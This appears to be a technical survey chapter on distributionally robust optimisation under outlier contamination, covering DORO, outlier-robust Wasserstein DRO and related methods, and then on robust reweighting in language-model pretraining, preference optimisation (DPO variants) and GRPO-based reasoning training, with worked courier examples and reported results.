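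## Protecting against outliers and shift at the same time

DRO protects rare groups by giving more weight to examples with high losses, but errors in the data often have high losses too. Suppose the courier firm has made 100 deliveries, 80 of 10 minutes and 20 of 30, and a clerk typed one of the 30s as 3,000. Under squared loss, this error raises ERM's quote from 14 minutes to 43.7, and raises the quote from CVaR over the worst 20% from 20 minutes to 159.5. ERM gives the false entry 1% of the weight, while CVaR gives it 5% because it averages the loss over only twenty records.

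If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records are false and have the highest losses, they make up a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the weight in a CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$. If 1% of the records are false, that share is 10% when $\alpha$ is 10% and 100% when $\alpha$ is 1%. The errors therefore do more damage when a user wants to protect a smaller group.

### Removing the hardest cases from COMPAS

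Zhai and colleagues, in *DORO* (2021), looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether a person will commit another crime within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases by ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and measured accuracy on new cases in four overlapping groups: white people, everyone else, men and women. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training and test losses of both DRO methods fell steadily, so the optimiser was working properly.

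The researchers then trained a model by ERM, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest losses, and repeated this with a new model. Five rounds removed 1,000 cases and left 4,049. On these, both DRO methods trained stably and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM became only slightly worse, but the DRO methods lost accuracy and became unstable again.

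The flipped labels are strong evidence because the researchers knew they were wrong. The deletions are harder to interpret. They show that the 1,000 deleted cases made DRO unstable, but not that those cases were errors, which nobody checked. A high loss can also mean that a correctly recorded person did something unexpected, and there must have been many such people, since even the best models in the study predicted only about 70% of new cases correctly. Deleting the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes the examples that DRO would weight most heavily.

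### DORO: trimming before the worst case

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), puts a min-min step inside a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q(P')}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)], \qquad \bar P=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon H \text{ for some } H.$$

The inner minimum removes the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution that fits worst. The adversary then picks the worst distribution in the uncertainty set $\mathcal Q(P')$ around what is left. In practice, training works as follows:

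1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Set aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the worst allowed reweighting of the rest. For CVaR, this means averaging the highest-loss fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining examples.
4. Change the model's settings by one step to lower this worst-case loss, and go back to step 1.

An example that the algorithm sets aside in step 2 early in training can count again later, once the model fits it better.

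The table applies the CVaR version to the courier firm's 100 records, with $\alpha$ at 20%:

| Fraction cut | 30-minute records left | False record left? | Quote (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | Yes | 159.5 |
| 1% | 19 | No | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | No | 20 |
| 15% | 5 | No | 15.9 |
| 20% | 0 | No | 10 |

Cutting 1% solves the problem and cutting 10% does no harm, but cutting 20% again deletes the remote district.

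### DORO's guarantee

The cut must be at least as large as the true share of errors. If it equals that share, the proof in *DORO* gives the following bound for CVaR, where $\hat\theta$ is the model that minimises the DORO objective:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

Both CVaRs are taken over the clean distribution, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the model's loss there. With 1% errors and $\alpha=20\%$, the right-hand side is about $\sigma$, so the excess could be as large as a typical loss. The bound shrinks faster as $\varepsilon$ falls if very high losses are rarer. For instance, if the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the excess is of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR, but only $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for the chi-square version.

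No learner can improve on these rates. The proof uses data that, like the courier firm's two 30s, fit both a contaminated and a clean explanation. A further theorem bounds the loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean population. That loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and $3\sigma/\alpha$ times the same square root.

These theorems describe the exact minimiser, which the training algorithm may not find for a neural network.

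### Results on faces and comments

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA's hair-colour task and on CivilComments, a collection of 269,038 online comments for training models to recognise toxic ones. They defined 16 overlapping groups in each, by combining the label with attributes such as sex, age or religion. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst group |
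|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

The clearest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where DORO recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost and raised accuracy in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy also rose in the other three comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On COMPAS, the best DORO model beat ERM in the worst group by only 0.4 percentage points.

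DORO also made training more stable than CVaR did, though less stable than ERM. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points with CVaR, 16.8 with DORO and 8.6 with ERM.

The best cut on CelebA was 0.5%, and larger cuts eventually lowered worst-group accuracy. Blond men, the smallest group, make up only 0.85% of the training images, so a cut of 1% could remove all of them. The best values of $\alpha$ were 20% to 25%, far above that group's share, so the guarantee for groups did not cover it at those values.

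The gains also depended on group labels, because the researchers chose each final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as ERM's 45.8%. Choosing by the lowest CVaR gave 39.8%, and choosing by the lowest DORO objective gave 41.3%. A user without group labels can therefore train with DORO but can't reliably tell which models are good.

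### Losses that depend on several people

DORO needs a separate loss for each example, which some problems do not have. One such problem is survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time, so removing one patient changes the losses of others.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, replace the sorting step with two sets of weights. If every patient starts with a weight of $1/n$, the first set $q'$ and the second set $q$ must satisfy

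$$q'_i \le \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,n}, \qquad q_i \le \frac{q'_i}{\alpha}.$$

The learner chooses $q'$ to lower the loss, and the adversary then chooses $q$ to raise it. When each example has its own loss, this is exactly the CVaR version of DORO. For the Cox model, the algorithm adjusts both sets of weights and the model in small alternating steps.

In simulations with contaminated data, training was stable with this method but unstable with ordinary f-divergence DRO. Kim and colleagues also report substantially better results for the worst group and competitive results overall on two standard survival datasets, METABRIC and FLC. The method identifies outliers by their effect on the loss, so too large a cut can remove a rare group of patients, just as it removed the remote district.

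### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Wasserstein sets have a different problem with outliers. Changing the false 3,000 back to 30 means moving 1% of the probability by 2,970 minutes, so the courier firm's records lie 29.7 minutes from the clean ones. A set with that radius contains the clean distribution, but also one in which every delivery takes nearly half an hour longer.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore measure the distance after allowing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability to change for free:

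$$W_p^\varepsilon(\bar P,Q)=\min_{P'}\;W_p(P',Q), \qquad P' \text{ within total-variation distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } \bar P.$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$, the distance from the records to the clean data is zero. The learner then minimises the worst expected loss over every $Q$ that lies within a radius $\rho$ and belongs to a family $\mathcal G$ of plausible clean distributions. One such family limits the variance in every direction.

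Without the family $\mathcal G$, the adversary could use the free 1% to add deliveries of any length, and the worst expected squared loss would be infinite. Suppose the firm sets $\rho=0$ and assumes that the standard deviation of clean delivery times is at most 10 minutes. The adversary must then remove practically all the weight on the 3,000-minute entry. It can move the freed 1% to other delivery times, but the limit on the standard deviation keeps the mean between 13.7 and 14.5 minutes, so the best quote is 14.1 minutes. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO with squared distance as the transport cost gives a quote of 43.7 minutes for every budget, the same as ERM.

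Nietert and colleagues bound the excess loss on the clean distribution. For $p=1$ and clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, the bound is of order

$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $L$ is the most that the loss of the best decision can change per unit of movement in the data. With 1% contamination, the second term inside the brackets is 1 in 100 dimensions and 10 in 10,000. They prove that this growth is unavoidable in their general setting. If the loss depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the features, $k$ replaces $d$.

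The restriction to $\mathcal G$ also makes the problem hard to solve, because the variance limit depends on an unknown mean. Nietert and colleagues first make a rough robust estimate of the mean and centre the family on it. The problem then has a dual, and for suitable convex losses it becomes a convex program.

### Modelling contamination and shift separately

An outlier-robust Wasserstein set treats false training records and future changes as one combined distance from the data. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), Li and colleagues argue for keeping them apart. An adversary first corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample. The test distribution then lies within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the clean distribution $P_\star$, and the learner's goal is

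$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_\star)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

The uncertainty set surrounds the clean distribution, although the learner sees only corrupted data.

Two sanity checks have been proposed for any method that protects against both outliers and distribution shift. If the training and test distributions differ only by contamination, the problem should reduce to an ordinary robust statistics problem. If there is no contamination, it should reduce to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

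According to Li and colleagues, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO fails the first check. They prove that as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the method approaches a variant of CVaR that keeps the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data with the highest losses. Using that variant, the courier firm would drop one of the genuine 30s, keep the 3,000 and quote 43.8 minutes. They also show that the worst-case squared loss is infinite for $p<2$, even when estimating a mean.

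Li and colleagues state the problem without the family $\mathcal G$, which weakens these objections. In the example above, the limit on the standard deviation removed the false entry. Nietert and colleagues also require that the loss grow no faster than the $p$-th power of the data, which excludes squared loss when $p<2$. The objection to a bound that grows with the number of dimensions remains valid.

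Li and colleagues avoid this growth by requiring the prediction to depend on a linear score $\theta\cdot x$ and the loss to be convex and Lipschitz in that score, as absolute error and the hinge loss are. If the labels are fixed, the worst-case loss is the average clean loss plus the norm penalty $\rho\zeta\|\theta\|$, where $\zeta$ is the Lipschitz constant. The penalty contains no data, so contamination can affect only the average.

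To estimate that average safely, the algorithm gives each example a multiplier $\beta_i$, which represents the slope of its loss. The inputs then affect the update of $\theta$ only through the average of $\beta_i x_i$. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the average of $\beta_i x_i$ by filtering out outliers.
2. Use this estimate and the penalty to update $\theta$.
3. Update each multiplier from its own example, without any cleaning.

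Skipping the cleaning in the third step is safe because a false example can distort only its own multiplier. The Lipschitz condition limits the size of every multiplier, so the filter still works in the next round.

The worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible by at most order

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|\theta^*\|\sqrt\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best model and $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the clean inputs in any direction. Four times as many errors double this bound. The number of dimensions does not appear in it, although the number of examples required grows slightly faster than $d/\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee, with an efficient algorithm, for contamination and shift together.

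The result is theoretical, and its guarantee does not extend to neural networks or squared loss. The guarantee covers movement of the inputs but not growth of a rare group. Under absolute loss, the courier firm would still quote the median of 10 minutes, which does not help if the remote district grows. Li and colleagues chose Wasserstein sets partly because f-divergence sets can amplify outliers. That choice leaves subpopulation shift to methods with weaker guarantees, such as DORO.

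### Outlier scores and a gentler penalty

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. A record that is ordinary at one hospital may look like an outlier at another, so cleaning each dataset separately can remove useful cases. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wasserstein distance that allows data to be discarded with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, instead of setting a fixed limit on how much can be discarded. Dropping one record in a hundred adds about 0.01 times the penalty's weight to the distance, however far away the record lies.

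Because the resulting set still contains contaminated distributions, the user must also supply a score that is high for suspicious records. The method subtracts this score from the loss, so the adversary gains less from using those records. On census incomes, Wang and colleagues gave high scores to people with capital gains above $20,000 but a recorded income of at most $50,000. Their method reached 84.6% accuracy, against 83.1% for ERM and 76.7% for a federated form of Wasserstein DRO. The score helped, although nobody established that the records it marked as suspicious were wrong.

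*A New Distributionally Robust Optimization Model Based on Maxiance Regularization* (Jin, Laeven and Lam) leaves the outliers in the data and reduces their influence. Its "dual DRO" penalises half the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn losses. This measure of inequality, due to the statistician Corrado Gini, replaces the standard deviation of the loss, which squares large deviations. Dual DRO applies the penalty by changing the values of the losses instead of their probabilities.

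In one test, Jin and colleagues estimated a median 100 times, each time from 1,000 observations. Dual DRO came within 0.01 of the true value 86 times, compared with 50 for Kullback-Leibler DRO. When they added 300 to the values of about 0.9% of the observations, the counts fell to 84 and 22. They designed the method to guard against overfitting rather than distribution shift, but it still gives high losses extra weight. If the penalty counts as much as the mean, the highest of 100 losses gets a weight of 1.99% instead of 1%.

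### What the user must supply

Each method replaces some missing knowledge with an assumption, and the user has to decide which assumptions are credible:

| Method | About the errors | About the shift | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORO | An upper limit on their share | The smallest group to protect | Group labels for choosing the final model |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Their share | A radius | A limit on the spread of clean data |
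| Li and colleagues | Their share | A radius | A limit on the spread of clean inputs, a bound on the size of the best weights, and a suitable loss |
| Wang and colleagues | A score for suspicious records and a price for discarding data | A price on movement | – |
| Dual DRO | Nothing | Nothing, as it targets overfitting | The strength of the penalty |

The share of errors is often the easiest of these to estimate, because a user can check a random sample of records by hand. If the courier firm compared 100 random entries with its drivers' logs and found one mistake, it could reasonably set DORO's cut at a few per cent. That would remove an entry of 3,000 minutes and keep most of the remote district's deliveries.

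## Robust optimisation in the training of language models

A language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word, is trained on far too much text for anyone to check by hand, as the courier firm can with a hundred delivery records. Web text includes specialist subjects, rare dialects and gibberish, all of which are hard to predict. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. A surprising judgement may be a mistake or a minority opinion. Li and colleagues list applications of DRO at both stages, and at each stage the developer has to decide whether to give hard examples more weight or less.

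### Reweighting topics instead of sentences

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 32 equally likely words.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found that extra training data can make a model worse. A model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When news made up 90% of the training sentences, the perplexity rose to 43. Using CVaR over single sentences raised it above 80, because the worst fifth of the sentences could all be garbled.

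Their alternative, topic CVaR, lets the adversary reweight only whole topics, and compares the model's loss on each topic with a baseline:

1. Sort the sentences into ten topics according to which words tend to occur together.
2. Fit a simple model to each topic that predicts each word from the one before it, and record its average loss as the baseline.
3. While training the main model, keep a running average of its loss on each topic, minus the baseline.
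4. Rank the topics by this excess loss. Starting from the top, give each topic a weight equal to its share of the data divided by $\alpha$, until the weights add up to one.
5. Update the model, multiplying the loss on each sentence by its topic's new weight divided by the topic's original share. Go back to step 3.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and three topics, listed from highest to lowest excess loss, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data. The first topic gets a weight of 50%, the second the remaining 50%, and the third nothing.

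Like minimax regret, topic CVaR corrects for topics that are inherently hard to predict. It subtracts the simple model's loss, which serves as an estimate of the unavoidable loss. Suppose the lowest achievable loss per word is 5.0 on news and 3.5 on reviews, and the model's current losses are 5.1 and 4.0. Ordinary CVaR would concentrate on news, where the loss is higher but can fall by only 0.1. Topic CVaR would concentrate on reviews, where the loss can fall by 0.5. When Oren and colleagues stopped subtracting the simple model's loss, training focused almost entirely on news.

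When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on new reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the added news had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. The hotel test is closer to real use, although hotel and restaurant reviews have much in common.

Values of $\alpha$ below 0.2 made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never went lower. They also kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its usual weight. When the training data contained only reviews and no protection was necessary, using $\alpha = 0.2$ raised perplexity by about 2 points.

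### DoReMi: using DRO to choose the data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used DRO to decide how much text a large model should see from each source, or domain, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{a}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of domain $i$, $L_i(\theta)$ is the model's average loss there, and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model. The method works as follows:

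1. Train a small reference model by ERM on an initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, using each domain's excess loss in place of its loss. At each step, mix a small equal share for every domain into the weights.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole training run and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model by ERM on text sampled in these proportions.

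Gibberish gets little weight because the reference model can't predict it either. Very easy text also gets little weight, because the proxy soon predicts it as well as the reference model does. But the baseline discounts only unpredictable text, so it may not discount fluent misinformation, which can be as learnable as accurate text.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of 22 domains, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It took 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the default mixture produced after 200,000, and choosing the mixture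 added only 8% to the computation.

Perplexity improved in all 22 domains, including those whose weights DoReMi had reduced. Worst-case training usually helps one group and hurts others somewhat, so an improvement everywhere suggests that the default mixture was inefficient. The large model itself has no worst-case guarantee, because it trains by ERM on a fixed mixture.

The chosen weights depend on the proxy. With a one-billion-parameter proxy, the largest increase went to OpenWebText, a different collection of web pages. On a second dataset with eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did not clearly improve on equal weights. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched the performance of a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

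Newer methods have overtaken DoReMi. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 48.50% for its own method and 48.22% for RegMix, the best earlier automatic method. DoReMi needed over 87 times as much computation as the new method to find its weights, which fluctuated widely during the search. The paper criticises DoReMi for putting too much weight on web pages, but RegMix puts even more weight on them, 87%, and was more accurate than DoReMi.

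### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a rater preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to raise the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, compared with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by minimising

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

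where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The value $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's recorded choice, so a pair has a high loss when the model disagrees with the rater.

Two methods reweight such pairs in opposite directions. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Kullback-Leibler version of DPO that weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, so pairs with high losses gain weight. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so pairs with high losses lose weight. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta'$ control how strongly the weights depend on the loss. These are the weights of the tilted loss, with a positive tilt for the first method and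 a negative one for the second.

The formula for Dr. DPO uses the reweighting under which the recorded preferences are most likely, so it is a min-min method of the kind used in robust statistics. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as distributionally robust optimisation against a worst case.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer a short answer to a prompt and 10% prefer a long one. Ordinary DPO ends up giving the short answer a preference probability of 90%. Setting $\tau$ and $\beta'$ to 1 gives:

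| Method | Weight on the pairs favouring the long answer, when the model is at 90% | Final preference probability for the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO | 10% | 90% |
| Kullback-Leibler DPO | 50% | 75% |

Dr. DPO gives the right result if the 10% pressed the wrong button, but it erases their preference if they really wanted long answers. The pairs are identical in both cases, as the two long deliveries were. The Kullback-Leibler version makes the model less certain, but the model still ranks the short answer higher for everyone. To serve both groups, the model needs information about who is asking.

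### Protecting groups and shifted preferences

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the rater's group to each prompt and minimises the loss of the worst group. All preference pairs in a group with a high loss gain weight, including the easy ones.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each training pair consisted of a preferred response, which was the most popular answer in that country, and a rejected response chosen at random from the other options. The robust method raised accuracy and lowered the loss for the worst-off country, mainly by giving more weight to two countries where the model had performed poorly at the start. They say that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. Using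 only the most popular answer also hides disagreement within each country, and the test included only countries used in training.

Xu and colleagues' method does not need group labels. Besides the Kullback-Leibler version, they offer a Wasserstein version, which penalises pairs whose loss is sensitive to small changes in the data. Their error bounds for both versions shrink as $1/n^{1/4}$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for ordinary DPO, though they leave open whether a better analysis could give the faster rate.

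In their first experiment, the training preferences favoured text expressing fear, and the test preferences moved gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when training and test preferences matched but got worse as they moved apart, while both robust versions stayed stable. A larger experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A reward model, a network that scores responses, ranked ten answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. On the 8-billion model, the Kullback-Leibler version with $\tau=0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 62% to 75% and the mathematics score from 3% to 22%, but the multi-step reasoning score fell from 44% to 36%.

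These results are weak evidence about human preferences, because reward models supplied the labels and the second experiment measured general abilities. After ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model also scored lower in mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from avoiding damage that DPO had done. The labels were unusually clean, since the answer rated best of ten is rarely worse than the one rated worst. Noisy labels could be a serious problem at settings such as $\tau=0.01$, where a pair whose loss is higher by 0.05 gets about 150 times the weight.

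*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to reward models as well as to DPO, mainly with total-variation sets. In each batch, the adversary moves weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 100 with a radius of 0.1, that pair gets 11% of the weight, so a single mislabelled pair can have a large effect.

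They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of preference data and tested them on two others, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with marked gains on reasoning. Switching datasets is a more realistic shift than changing the reward formula, but all three are research datasets rather than records of how people use a deployed model.

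Training the language model also causes a distribution shift for the reward model. As the language model improves, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Developers can observe the new answers, so they can adapt the reward model to them rather than prepare for a worst case. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the language model's latest answers, and reports faster training and better results on an evaluation dataset.

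### Discounting mislabelled pairs

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a dataset of about 170,000 conversations. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks as the raters did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the preferred answer in the dataset. The results in per cent were:

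| Swapped pairs | DPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |

The improvement without any swaps suggests that the original labels already contained errors, as Wu and colleagues argue. But Dr. DPO had a higher win rate with 40% of pairs swapped than with none, even though its accuracy fell, so win rate is not a reliable measure of resistance to errors. Random swaps are also easier to handle than a bias shared by many raters. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong. If most raters make the same mistake, the correctly labelled pairs have the high losses, and Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

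*TPO* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to labels, alongside protection for groups and shifted prompts. Suppose the adversary may swap a recorded choice with probability at most $\rho$. A swap raises the loss by exactly $m$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\ell+\rho\max(0,m).$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin on each pair grows. The worst-case loss for a single pair is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 10%, that margin is about 2.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 90%. The method limits the model's confidence in every label, so it does not need to identify the wrong ones.

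### Reasoning tasks

For mathematics and logic puzzles, developers can often replace human raters with a program that checks answers. Reinforcement learning then makes successful answers more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model gives several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the average for that problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they score the same, so the problem has no effect on the update.

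Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the GRPO loss does not reliably show which tasks DRO should give more weight, because it can be the same for a task the model always fails as for one it always solves. They therefore base the weights on rewards. Always choosing the worst task also worked badly, because nearly all the weight went to one task and the others stagnated. Their weights depend on how fast each task is improving as well as how poorly the model does on it. They also control the mix of problems in each batch, so that tasks with many uninformative problems still have their intended influence.

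The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on puzzles, pattern-finding, science questions and mathematics. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant that skips uninformative problems. Average accuracy remained competitive. The method protects against a new mix of known tasks, which is a realistic concern for a general-purpose model, but not against a new kind of task.

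*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them. One version gives more weight to groups with high losses. Another keeps the total number of attempts fixed but gives more to groups whose results vary more. In theory, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the variance. With an average of four attempts and two equally common groups, one with nine times the variance of the other, the groups should get six and two.

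They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Parameters | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may overstate the results. In a separate small study, reweighting raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. Most of the evaluation used standard mathematics tests, so it is stronger evidence of better use of training time than of protection against a shift in what users ask. The adversary also relied on the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. That may be why it gave extra weight to problems at the edge of the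 model's ability instead of those the model always failed.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the model's own answers instead. For each prompt, training raises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, and the user can choose that fraction when using the model. This makes the model less likely to sample a bad answer to a familiar prompt but does not prepare it for unfamiliar prompts.

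Automatic checking does not eliminate false data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers. A problem with a wrong answer key can also look very hard, because the program rejects every correct solution. If problems are grouped by task, the sound problems in a group dilute the faulty one's effect on the weights, but if they are grouped by difficulty, faulty problems can collect in the hardest group, where an adversary that gives more weight to groups with more failures would emphasise them.
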